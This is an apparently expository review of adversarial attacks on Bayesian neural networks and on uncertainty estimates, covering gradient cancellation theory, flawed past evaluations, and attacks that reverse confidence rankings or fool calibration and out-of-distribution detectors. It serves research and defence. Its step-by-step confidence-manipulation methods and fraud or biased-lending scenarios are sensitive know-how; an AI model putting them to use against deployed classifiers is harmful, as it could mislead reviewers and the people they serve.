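Suppose each input has two values, x_1 and x_2, and x_2 is 0 throughout the data. The networks f(x) = x_1 + c·x_2 all give the same outputs on the data, so training can't determine c. If an ordinary training run ends at c = 50, an attacker can change the output a lot by changing x_2 slightly. A Bayesian network averages the outputs over possible values of c. If its prior gives c and −c equal weight, the average output is x_1, and changing x_2 has no effect on it.

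Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, extended this idea to large networks. They call the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce the data manifold; it is the thin sheet of natural images that other researchers describe. Their theorem states that in the limit of unlimited data and very wide networks, at almost every point x on the manifold,

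average of ∇ₓL(x, w) over the posterior = 0,

where L(x, w) is the loss of the network with weights w. An attacker who follows this average gradient has no direction to move in. The proof has three steps:

1. A wide enough network trained on unlimited data reaches zero loss everywhere on the manifold. The loss doesn't change along the manifold, so any gradient must be at right angles to it.
2. Take a network whose gradient at x is v, and add a function that is zero on the manifold but slopes the other way off it. The new network has the same outputs on the manifold and the gradient −v. A wide enough network can represent it.
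3. Both networks fit the data equally well. If the prior favours neither, they have the same posterior probability and their gradients cancel.

The theorem assumes that:

- the network is wide enough to represent the true function, with differentiable units that meet a technical condition on what they can represent together;
- the input and feature spaces are closed and smooth;
- the training data are unlimited, and training converges completely;
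- the data manifold is smooth almost everywhere, and the data distribution on it is not degenerate;
- the loss is a convex function of the difference between prediction and target;
- the prior is uniform, or wide enough to be nearly so;
- the prediction averages over the exact posterior.

The third step has a gap because networks with gradient v could take up more of the posterior than those with gradient −v, even if every network has an opposite. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same six researchers, describes the cancellation in the earlier paper as a conjecture and proves it for a narrower case. The proof assumes that the data manifold is flat (a linear subspace) and that the weights have independent normal priors. An infinitely wide Bayesian network then becomes a Gaussian process, whose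 average prediction at x is a weighted sum of similarities between x and the training points. For the usual similarity functions, moving x at right angles to the flat manifold has no first-order effect on any term in this sum. The result holds for any amount of training data, but Bortolussi and colleagues expect it to hold only approximately for curved manifolds.

They also prove the result for the network's output rather than its loss, which is more informative. A loss that can't be negative has zero gradient wherever it equals zero. Under the 2020 assumptions, each network's loss gradient would therefore be zero on the manifold even without averaging, though the network could still be easy to fool.

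One small regression test used two inputs, with data along a line. The output's average slope at right angles to the line was 0.013 to 0.048 for Bayesian networks with 512 hidden units, depending on the assumed noise, compared with 0.123 for an ordinary network of the same size. Although the Bayesian average was close to zero, the slopes of the individual networks still varied, as the theory allows.

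### Attacks weaker than random noise

Carbone and colleagues tested Bayesian networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. They trained some with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and others with variational inference, which needs less computation and fits a simple distribution to the posterior. The gradient shrank as they averaged over more sampled networks and was close to zero with 100. They attacked 500 images with a budget of 0.1, using FGSM, 15-step PGD and a control that randomly added or subtracted 0.1 at each pixel. The table gives the accuracy on the altered images.

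| Data and training method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random signs did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that the vanishing gradient had made the attacks ineffective. The result also shows that the gradient attacks failed to find errors that were possible within their budget. In the first row, random signs caused errors on 15% of the images and PGD on only 3%. A competent attack should do at least as well as random signs, so these accuracies can't be close to the worst case.

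Carbone and colleagues also trained more than a thousand networks. Among those trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the more accurate ones changed their predictions less under FGSM, whereas the most accurate ordinary networks tended to be less robust. This comparison used only FGSM, with a different budget for each training method.

The 2022 paper reported lower accuracies, using networks with one hidden layer. At the same budget of 0.1 on MNIST, accuracy under PGD was 86.4% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 50.8% with variational inference and 33.4% for an ordinary network. Bortolussi and colleagues also used ZOO, which estimates the gradient from small changes in the model's output, and it too was less effective against Bayesian networks. But an estimated gradient can also vanish if a network's probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that they hardly change.

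### Conditions that rule out confident errors

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, took a different approach, based on uncertainty. They count an input as adversarial only if the model's mistaken answer is confident, and they include confident answers to meaningless images. With a confidence threshold of 0.9 and two classes, they prove that a Bayesian network has no such inputs if it meets two conditions:

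- Invariance: the network gives the correct class a probability of 1 on every training image, and on every image that a label-preserving transformation, such as a small shift, can make from it.
- Uncertainty: the network's output is continuous, so each of these images has a small ball around it in which confidence stays above 0.9. Everywhere outside these balls, mutual information must exceed 0.325 nats, the entropy of a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1.

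In the proof, the network is confident and right inside each ball. Outside the balls, mutual information exceeds 0.325 nats. Predictive entropy is at least as large, so the confidence must be below 0.9.

Without invariance, the result would be trivial, because a model could avoid confident errors by being unsure about everything except its training images. Gal and Smith illustrate the role of invariance with a problem in which the two classes are concentric spheres. A network that is invariant to rotation needs only one training point from each sphere, because rotations produce all the others. But nobody can list all the transformations that preserve a photograph's label.

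The uncertainty condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it requires low confidence wherever the network might be wrong. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they don't prove such a network exists. They looked for evidence by training a network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on artificial digits. With a budget of 0.1, an iterated attack changed the label of 14% of the images, and random noise changed 10%. For an ordinary network, these rates were 52% and 3%. However, the attack drew only one new set of weights for each gradient, so it was a weak attack on a model that averages over many sets.

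### How to attack an average

Let p_i be the probability that sampled network i gives the correct class. An attacker with n samples can try to raise either of two quantities:

loss of the average prediction = −log((p_1 + … + p_n)/n),

average of the separate losses = −(log p_1 + … + log p_n)/n.

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of several networks, so an attacker should raise the loss of that average prediction. Suppose there are two classes, and two networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. Attacking the second network, which is already fooled, can lower the average probability by at most 0.01, while attacking the first can lower it by up to 0.49. Yet a small change in the second network's logits affects the average of the separate losses 49 times as much as the same change in the first's, whereas the two changes affect the loss of the average prediction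 equally. Carbone and colleagues averaged the gradients of the separate losses.

The number of samples matters too. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, point out that the attacker computes the perturbation with one random set of networks, while the model classifies the result with another. For linear classifiers, they prove that the attack fails exactly when, for every wrong class,

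lead / (‖g‖ cos α) > length of the perturbation,

where the lead is the correct class's advantage over the wrong class, g is the gradient of that lead at prediction time and α is the angle between the perturbation and the direction that reduces the lead fastest. (If α is 90 degrees or more, the attack can't succeed.) At 60 degrees, the perturbation has to be twice as long as in the best direction. Drawing more networks makes the attacker's gradient less noisy and so tends to reduce the angle. This matters especially if the average gradient is small while individual gradients vary widely, as Bortolussi and colleagues predict for Bayesian networks. An attacker who draws too few networks then mostly follows noise.

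*Comment on Adv-BNN* (Zimmermann, 2019) had already shown how misleading this can be. Liu and colleagues' defence, Adv-BNN, combines a Bayesian network with adversarial training. They tested it with a form of PGD that draws one set of weights per step, whereas Zimmermann averaged the gradients over several sets. The table shows accuracy on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes.

| Model and attack | Budget 0.035 | Budget 0.07 |
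|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with adversarial training, PGD | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN, one set of weights per step | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| Adv-BNN, averaged gradients | 30.3% | 8.6% |

The Bayesian network's apparent advantage disappeared. Zimmermann still averaged the gradients of separate losses, and using the gradient of the average prediction's loss might have made the attack stronger. Training Adv-BNN against the averaged attack raised its accuracy to 31.2% and 13.4%, though Zimmermann thought the training settings might explain the gain.

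Other tests gave Bayesian networks adversarial images made for an ordinary network. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) did this with traffic signs in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*. On PGD images with a budget of 0.10, the ordinary network's accuracy was 2.4% and the Bayesian networks' was 73% to 79%. Because the images were designed to fool the ordinary network, this result shows only that they transferred poorly. A second ordinary network might also have classified many of them correctly.

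### Errors in the earlier experiments

Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind the main claims of robustness and found that all of it applied the softmax twice. A Bayesian network outputs averaged probabilities, but standard attack software is designed to take logits and applies a softmax to them. With ten classes, the second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, and this flattening weakens the attack.

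Carbone and colleagues' networks also had logits so large that the gradient was exactly zero for many images, a case of gradient masking. To get a usable gradient, Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100, removed the extra softmax and attacked the loss of the average prediction. They then tested the resulting images on the original networks, without the division.

| Network on MNIST | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
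|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.1% |

The drop is only partly due to the corrections, because the new attack could also change each pixel by three times as much. Feng and colleagues report a budget of 0.3, and Carbone and colleagues report 0.1.

The code for Smith and Gal's detector, which they tested on photographs of cats and dogs, had other faults. It left the network's normalization layers in training mode, so the output for an image depended on the other images in its batch. Clean, noisy and adversarial images went through in separate batches, which could have helped the detector tell them apart. The code also clipped the noisy images to between 0 and 1, although their pixel values ran up to 255. This destroyed most of their content and gave them very low uncertainty, so the detector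 accepted them as harmless, which inflated its scores. After Feng and colleagues fixed these faults, the detector did no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. The AUC of 0.73 that Smith and Gal reported for mutual information is therefore unreliable.

In 2021, Jiaru Zhang and colleagues proposed a training penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust. They tested it with an attack that took its gradient from one randomly chosen network and used a step size many thousands of times larger than the perturbation budget. Correcting the attack lowered accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 4.2% on MNIST with a budget of 0.16.

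### Corrected attacks on four kinds of Bayesian network

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with four methods: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Monte Carlo dropout and two forms of variational inference. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo only for a small convolutional network with about 100,000 weights. One form of variational inference, parameter-space inference, gives each weight its own independent distribution. The other, function-space inference, works with the distribution over the functions that the network computes, and Feng and colleagues consider it the state of the art for uncertainty estimates.

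The perturbation budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. PGD took 40 steps and sampled ten networks at each step, and the final prediction averaged the outputs of 100 networks. The table gives accuracy under attack for the small convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and for a larger network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
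|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 21.4% | 0.6% | 32.8% | 6.7% | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.2% | 0.5% | 18.5% | 5.4% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Parameter-space inference | 2.6% | 0.6% | 14.0% | 5.5% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
| Function-space inference | 41.9% | 0.6% | 23.9% | 5.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary network | 37.2% | 1.1% | 34.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% | 4.7% |

Under PGD, every network did worse than random guessing, and on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the ordinary network did slightly better than the Bayesian ones. An evaluator who used only FGSM would have concluded that function-space inference made the CIFAR-10 network much more robust.

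Almost any undefended network fails at these budgets, so small differences in robustness could go unnoticed. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with smaller budgets. Accuracy varied a lot with the random seed and training settings, but the Bayesian networks had no marked advantage.

To test detection, they mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers and had the system reject the inputs with the highest predictive entropy. They raised the share rejected from 0% to 99% and averaged the accuracy on the accepted images. If the network gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong, a perfect detector raises accuracy from 50% to 100% by the time it has rejected half the inputs, and averages 87.5%. Random rejection averages 50%, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first averages 12.5%.

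Their attack, PGD+, spends 40 steps making the network wrong and another 40 lowering its predictive entropy, without exceeding the original budget.

Bayesian networks are also often used to recognize unfamiliar data, so Feng and colleagues ran a similar test with images from another dataset in place of the attacked ones. They mixed images of clothing with images of digits, and images of house numbers with CIFAR-10 photographs. An unfamiliar image has no right answer, and the attacker used PGD to make the network certain about it. The table gives average accuracy on the accepted images.

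| Data and method | Adversarial images, PGD+ | Unfamiliar images, no attack | Unfamiliar images, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 60.2% | 83.9% | 47.2% |
| MNIST, Monte Carlo dropout | 27.3% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| MNIST, parameter-space inference | 20.3% | 83.9% | 18.0% |
| MNIST, function-space inference | 17.5% | 84.1% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout | 19.7% | 77.5% | 15.3% |
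| CIFAR-10, parameter-space inference | 19.9% | 79.2% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10, function-space inference | 20.1% | 80.5% | 15.2% |

In most rows, the attack made the detector reject ordinary images and accept the attacked or unfamiliar ones. Even plain PGD, which ignores uncertainty, had much the same effect on adversarial images, with averages of 20% to 23% on CIFAR-10. FGSM was too weak to reverse the ranking. When it attacked the uncertainty of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10, the average stayed between 73% and 78%.

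Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better than random rejection on MNIST, averaging 60.2%, although its average fell to 41.3% on Fashion-MNIST. Feng and colleagues' conclusion that detection failed for every method is therefore too strong for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Closer approximations to the posterior may give uncertainty estimates that are harder to manipulate, though they don't protect the predictions. Feng and colleagues leave open how larger networks trained this way would perform.

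### How the theorem can be true

Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theory of Carbone and colleagues, only its use to explain the experiments. Real networks have limited width and data, and most use a crude approximation to the posterior. Carbone and colleagues wrote that they had no rigorous way to tell how close a network is to the limit. Some cancellation probably occurred in their experiments, since the gradients of single sampled networks were much larger than the average gradient. But FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it can still use an average gradient that is tiny but not zero.

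Even a gradient of exactly zero would not rule out errors nearby. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 − 50x_2², where x_2 is the displacement from the data manifold. The slope is zero on the manifold, where x_2 = 0, but at x_2 = 0.2 the lead is −1 and the model is wrong. The gradient at the original input gives FGSM no direction to move in. PGD with a random start moves off the manifold before it computes its first gradient, so it can follow the slope from there.

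The criticized researchers do not appear to have published a reply. Later work has begun to use the stronger attacks. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tests Bayesian networks with 50-step PGD, an attack on predictive entropy and a version of PGD+. It uses a Bayesian network without further protection as the undefended baseline.

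## Can an attacker change the confidence and leave the answer alone?

The strongest attacks on Bayesian networks caused a network to give wrong answers and then made it highly confident in them. An attacker can also change only the model's confidence and leave every answer as it was. Monitoring accuracy won't reveal this attack, but a system that uses confidence to decide which answers to accept may now accept the wrong ones.

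### Raising and lowering confidence

Let k be the class that the model predicts for the unaltered input x. Its probability p_k(x) is the model's confidence. To raise the confidence, the attacker solves

maximize p_k(x + δ) subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every input value i, with k still the predicted class.

To lower it, the attacker minimizes the same probability under the same conditions. A gradient-sign step serves either purpose:

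raise: x' = x + ε sign(∇ₓp_k(x)),

lower: x' = x − ε sign(∇ₓp_k(x)).

If the prediction is right, the step that lowers confidence is the same as FGSM, because the loss −log p_k rises as p_k falls. The attacker just has to stop before the decision boundary. The step that raises confidence is a targeted attack toward the class the model already predicts.

In the earlier logistic regression example with 1,000 input features, a budget of ε moves the score by up to 20ε. For an input with a score of 1 and a confidence of 0.73, an ε of 0.04 can lower the confidence to 0.55 or raise it to 0.86 without changing the answer, which would take an ε above 0.05. An attacker can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence with a much smaller ε. Suppose the model gets one input right with a score of 1, and another wrong with a score of 0.8 towards the wrong class. If the attacker lowers the first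 score and raises the second by slightly more than 0.1 each, the wrong answer becomes the more confident one. This takes an ε just over 0.005, about a tenth of what it takes to change the first answer.

### Ten inputs and two errors

Suppose a selective system receives ten inputs, classifies eight of them correctly and answers only the five with the highest confidence. The two errors initially have the lowest confidence, and an attack raises them to the top of the ranking.

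| | Five most confident | Five least confident | Accuracy on answered inputs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5 right | 3 right, 2 wrong | 100% | 80% |
| After the attack | 3 right, 2 wrong | 5 right | 60% | 80% |

A system with a fixed threshold would do a little better. If the threshold accepted the original five inputs, the system would now answer seven and get 71% of them right.

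To compare rankings without choosing a threshold, researchers average the selective risk over all levels of coverage, which gives the area under the risk-coverage curve. Here, that is the average of the ten error rates on the most confident input, the two most confident, and so on up to all ten. It is 3.1% before the attack and 48.6% after it. A random ranking would average 20%, the overall error rate, so after the attack the confidence ranks the inputs worse than chance.

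### Reversing the ranking on ImageNet

Galil and El-Yaniv automated this reversal in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021). For each image, their attack does the following:

1. Compute the sign of the gradient of the confidence in the predicted class.
2. If the prediction is right, take the lowering step. If it is wrong, take the raising step.
3. If the predicted class has changed, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times.
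4. If no attempt preserves the prediction, leave the image alone.

They tested it on ImageNet, mainly as a black-box attack, in which the attacker computes gradients on substitute networks and gets only predicted labels from the target. The substitutes were ten ResNet50 networks, except in one test on an ensemble. The table gives the average selective risk, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Target and confidence score | Error with no abstention | No attack | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 |
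|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, softmax | 24.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNetB0, softmax | 22.3% | 6.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% |
| MobileNetV2, softmax | 28.2% | 9.0% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| MobileNetV2, entropy over 30 dropout passes | 28.2% | 9.5% | 21.3% | 27.5% |
| Five ResNet50s, substitutes of other designs | 22.4% | 6.4% | 18.2% | 29.1% |
| Five ResNet50s, ResNet50 substitutes | 22.4% | 6.4% | 27.9% | 38.1% |

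A value above the error with no abstention means the confidence ranks images worse than chance. At ε = 0.05 this was true of every target except the dropout network, whose ranking was about as good as chance. A budget of 0.005, little more than one step of an 8-bit image, was enough when the substitutes shared the target's design. Ensembles and dropout helped somewhat, but the risk still rose far above its normal level.

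Galil and El-Yaniv also tried an ε of 0.0005, which doubled the average selective risk of the single ResNet50 to 14.2%. An ordinary image file can't store changes that small, so this attacker would have to feed numbers straight into the network.

When the attacker had full access to EfficientNetB0 and used ε = 0.005, nearly all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong. The overall error rate is about 22%, so the attack had moved almost all of the network's errors to the top of the confidence ranking.

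Training a network to abstain did not prevent this. SelectiveNet has a separate output that decides whether to answer. One version, trained on CIFAR-10, answered 77.8% of the images with a selective risk (the error rate on answered images) of 0.67%. A white-box attack on that output with ε = 0.005 raised the risk to 7.72%, and attacking the softmax confidence instead raised it to 8.29%. The network's overall error rate is 6.46%, and 8.29% of 77.8% is 6.45%, so under the softmax attack the network answered almost every image it misclassified. Similarly, in dropout networks, attacking the softmax score with dropout switched off did more damage at larger values of ε than attacking the entropy directly.

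Step 2 is the main practical obstacle because the attacker has to know which predictions are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model in place of the true labels. But if that model makes the same mistake as the target, the attack will lower the confidence in the mistake, which helps the defender. Some attackers don't care which predictions are correct. For example, an attacker who wants a lender to fail could raise the confidence of every "approve" and lower the confidence of every "reject".

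The attack is also easier to detect than the constant accuracy suggests. In the ten-input example, 40% of the accepted answers are wrong, so an operator who monitors the error rate among accepted answers would discover the attack once the true labels are known.

### Doing without the labels

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, dropped the distinction between right and wrong predictions. For any uncertainty measure U, their attacker solves

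minimize γU(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ < ε,

with γ = 1 to make the model overconfident and γ = −1 to make it underconfident. They concentrated on overconfidence. For dropout networks and ensembles, one option is to minimize the variance of the predictions directly. Another is to raise the average probability of the class that the model already favours, which draws all the predictions towards the same answer and so lowers both the variance and the entropy.

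Changing only the confidence is easier than getting a misclassified image past a detector. The misclassified image has to go well past the decision boundary before the sampled networks agree on the wrong class, while an attacker who leaves the answer alone can move the image directly away from the boundary. Ledda and colleagues found that their attacks manipulated uncertainty more effectively than attacks that also had to cause an error. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) adds that such attacks don't need labels, which makes them attractive when a person or another program acts on the uncertainty.

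### Four attacks on calibration

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, measured how far such attacks can separate confidence from accuracy. Each of their four attacks keeps the predicted class k:

- The underconfidence attack minimizes p_k − p_j, where j is the strongest other class.
- The overconfidence attack minimizes 1 − p_k.
- The maximum miscalibration attack makes the model underconfident where it is right and overconfident where it is wrong.
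- The random confidence attack draws a target confidence for each input and moves the model towards it.

Only the maximum miscalibration attack needs the true labels. The main tests used a version of Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack. The attacker could see the model's probabilities but not its weights, and was allowed 1,000 attempts per image within a max-norm limit of 0.05. The targets were a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer with 93.5%. The table gives results on 500 test images.

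| Attack | ResNet-50, average confidence | ResNet-50, ECE | Transformer, average confidence | Transformer, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | 0.882 | 0.064 |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 | 0.404 | 0.572 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.974 | 0.043 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.616 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.471 | 0.549 |

The overconfidence attack improved the transformer's calibration because the transformer had been slightly underconfident, and the attack raised its average confidence closer to its accuracy. ECE is a poor measure of the harm here. If a model is right 93.5% of the time and gives every answer a confidence near 1, its ECE is only about 0.065, but a confidence threshold can no longer separate its errors from its correct answers.

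In theory, the maximum miscalibration attack can do much more damage than the table shows. If a K-class model has accuracy q, the worst case gives every error a confidence of 1 and every correct answer a confidence of 1/K. The ECE is then

(1 − q) + q(1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K,

or 0.991 for the ResNet-50. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of attempts. Their underconfidence objective is probably also responsible, because it has nothing left to gain once two classes tie, and a tie can leave each with a probability near 0.5. If every correct answer had a confidence of 0.5 and every error a confidence of 1, the ECE would be 0.56, close to what they measured.

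Lowering confidence took far fewer queries than raising it. Starting from a confidence of about 0.9 on the ResNet-50, an attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower it by ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it towards 1. The shape of the softmax explains part of the difference. With two classes, lowering confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 changes the gap between the logits by 0.81, while raising it to 0.99 changes the gap by 2.40.

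Existing adversarial-example detectors often missed these attacks. On CIFAR-100, a detector that looks for unusual frequency patterns had an AUC of 1.00 against the ordinary Square Attack, 0.71 against the underconfidence version and 0.52 against the overconfidence version. But its AUC was still 0.95 or higher against some gradient-based versions on traffic signs.

Obadinma and colleagues tested recalibration methods and defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. The table gives some of their results for CIFAR-100. Every row uses a ResNet-50 except the last, which uses an adversarially trained network of a different design, taken from the RobustBench leaderboard.

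| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Training on PGD examples | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Altered outputs that mislead query attacks | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| Network from RobustBench | 62.2% | 0.190 | 0.209 |

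Their method, compression scaling, squeezes all confidences into the top of the range. This lowers the ECE of an accurate model because most of its answers deserve high confidence. But the method is meant to keep the inputs roughly in their original order, so it can't undo a reversed ranking. In the ten-input example, the two errors would still have the highest confidence. Altering the outputs works against an attacker who relies on queries, but its success here is weak evidence of how it would do against attackers who can compute gradients. The RobustBench network changed least, but it was badly calibrated to begin with.

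### Steering a whole distribution

A model that predicts a number has no predicted class to preserve, but an attacker can still separate the prediction from its uncertainty. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, describe two objectives. One moves an average under the model's predictive distribution, such as the mean or the expected profit, towards a target value G:

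minimize (average of g(x', y) − G)² subject to ‖x' − x‖₂ ≤ ε.

The other moves the entire distribution towards one that the attacker has chosen:

minimize KL(chosen distribution ‖ model's prediction at x').

Both attacks need only samples from the model's predictive distribution and their gradients, so they also work on models with approximate posteriors.

In linear regression with known noise, the predictive variance at an input x is xᵀΛ⁻¹x + σ², where Λ⁻¹ describes the remaining uncertainty about the weights and σ² is the noise in the data. The attacker controls only x and so cannot reduce the variance below σ². Arce and colleagues tried to quadruple the variance without changing the mean. They note that this is unlikely to work on a model trained on plenty of data, because noise then makes up nearly all of the variance. With only ten observations, the attack moved inputs away from the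 training data, to regions where the model is less certain. One input in the middle of the data needed a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 2, and a norm of 1 was not enough.

In a more realistic example, a winery reports slightly false chemical measurements to a rating agency that predicts quality with a small Bayesian neural network. The winery tries to double the predicted mean and quadruple the variance. With ε = 0.7, the attack raised the predicted probability of a score above 7.5 from nearly zero to more than 0.9. In a related attack on the wine's expected market value, a winery that knew the training data but not the network's design did almost as well as one that knew everything. A version that computed the gradient only once, as FGSM does, needed a larger perturbation and gave less stable results.

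For classification, Arce and colleagues trained a Bayesian network on MNIST digits and used letters as unfamiliar inputs. Their attacks raised the network's predictive entropy on the digits and lowered it on the letters. Raising entropy was easier than lowering it, as in the calibration attacks on photographs. With ε = 0.5, the network became so uncertain about the digits that entropy barely separated them from letters, and accuracy on the accepted images fell sharply at every threshold. The network had only two hidden layers of ten units, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models. The attacks did not require the predicted digit to stay the same.

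### Making unfamiliar inputs look familiar

When a digit classifier receives a letter, every answer is wrong, so an attacker knows without labels that raising the confidence will do harm. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, took gradient-sign steps towards the class the model already predicted. The models rejected any image with a confidence below 0.9. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images they rejected. Models trained on MNIST received letters, with ε = 0.1, and models trained on CIFAR-10 received house numbers, with ε = 0.016. DUQ measures how close an image's features are to the centre of each class, while DUE and SNGP apply a Gaussian process to the features.

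| Model | Letters, no attack | Letters, attacked | House numbers, no attack | House numbers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 44% | 26% | 53% | 43% |
| Deep ensemble with FGSM training | 65% | 52% | 98% | 90% |
| DUQ | 98% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| DUE | 69% | 1% | 95% | 81% |
| SNGP | 80% | 17% | 90% | 2% |

The ensembles appear to hold up well, especially with FGSM training, but Zeng and colleagues attacked them with a single step and the other models with ten. When they quadrupled ε on images of house numbers, the plain ensemble rejected 76% of them, more than it rejected without an attack, probably because the single large step overshot. Feng and colleagues later used many steps against Bayesian networks and made them more confident on unfamiliar images than on ordinary ones.

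### Graphs, where doubt is harder to create

Lowering confidence is sometimes harder than raising it. A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network, such as accounts linked by payments, and an attacker changes its output by adding or removing links. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, found that raising confidence worked well but that the underconfidence objective used for photographs often failed. An attacker can't add or remove a fraction of a link, and changing a single link may be enough to change the predicted class. The objective also makes such a change more likely, because it pushes the runner-up class towards first place.

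They replaced it with the KL divergence between the prediction and a uniform distribution,

Σ p_k log(K p_k),

which is zero only when all K classes have the same probability. Their attack also avoids links likely to change the class, restores the original class after a flip, and explores several sequences of changes at once. In a test on 100 nodes, it lowered confidence by an average of 0.36 and kept the predicted class every time. The simpler attack managed 0.29 and succeeded on 76 nodes. Changing links at random lowered confidence by 0.24, so the optimization added only about half as much again.

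The resulting calibration errors were far smaller than those for photographs. On PubMed, a network of medical papers, the ECE of a model with temperature scaling was 0.074 under the simpler attack and 0.135 under the improved one.

Dang and colleagues also state a theorem that more accurate models are more vulnerable to ideal underconfidence and overconfidence attacks. The underconfidence half follows directly, since a model with accuracy q and confidence 1/K on every input has an ECE of q − 1/K, which increases with q. The overconfidence half can't be right, because their formula gives a perfect classifier an ECE of (K − 1)/K, while a classifier that is always right and always certain has an ECE of zero.

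### Who could gain?

Lowering a model's confidence in correct answers creates work for people. Ledda and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has to recheck tumour scans that the system had analysed correctly. The delay helps an attacker who wants to disrupt the hospital. A fraudster can also gain from delay. If a payment network labels an account fraudulent with 99% confidence, the bank may block it automatically. Dang and colleagues suggest that linking the account to both honest and dishonest accounts could lower the score to 60%, which would send the case to a reviewer and give the fraudster more time.

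An attacker can raise a model's confidence in a wrong answer so that nobody reviews it. A fraudster already classified as an honest customer could do this by adding links to trusted accounts. In crowd monitoring, police might trust a count that bad light has made far too low if an attacker raised the model's confidence in it. Someone who wants to cause harm would gain from this mistake, but most people with an interest in the count would not.

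Some systems choose among several experts, human or automated, when they hand off a case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes an attacker who alters inputs to send more cases to an associate, who then earns more. Another version of the attack sends cases to a less accurate expert.

A model's owner can also be the attacker, and doesn't need to perturb the inputs. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that an owner can train a model to give low confidence on chosen kinds of input while still labelling them correctly. A lender could use such a model to send applicants from one group to a slow manual review and give the low confidence as the reason. An audit that checked only accuracy would not detect this.

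## Does adversarial training make confidence trustworthy?

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when an attacker perturbs the input. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) argues that this training also protects against attacks that change only the network's confidence, so developers don't need a separate defence. The evidence supports only part of this claim.

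### Why robust networks are less confident

The argument starts with two classes, A and B. Suppose an image belongs to class A with probability z. With unlimited data, ordinary training has the lowest loss when the network outputs z. Now suppose an attacker can lower the probability of the correct class by β, whichever class that is. If the network gives class A a probability of α on the unaltered image, its expected loss under attack is

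−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β),

which is lowest at α = z − β(2z − 1).

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the best output is 0.74. The network learns probabilities that suit attacked images, which makes it underconfident on unaltered images, where its entropy is at least as high as an ordinary network's.

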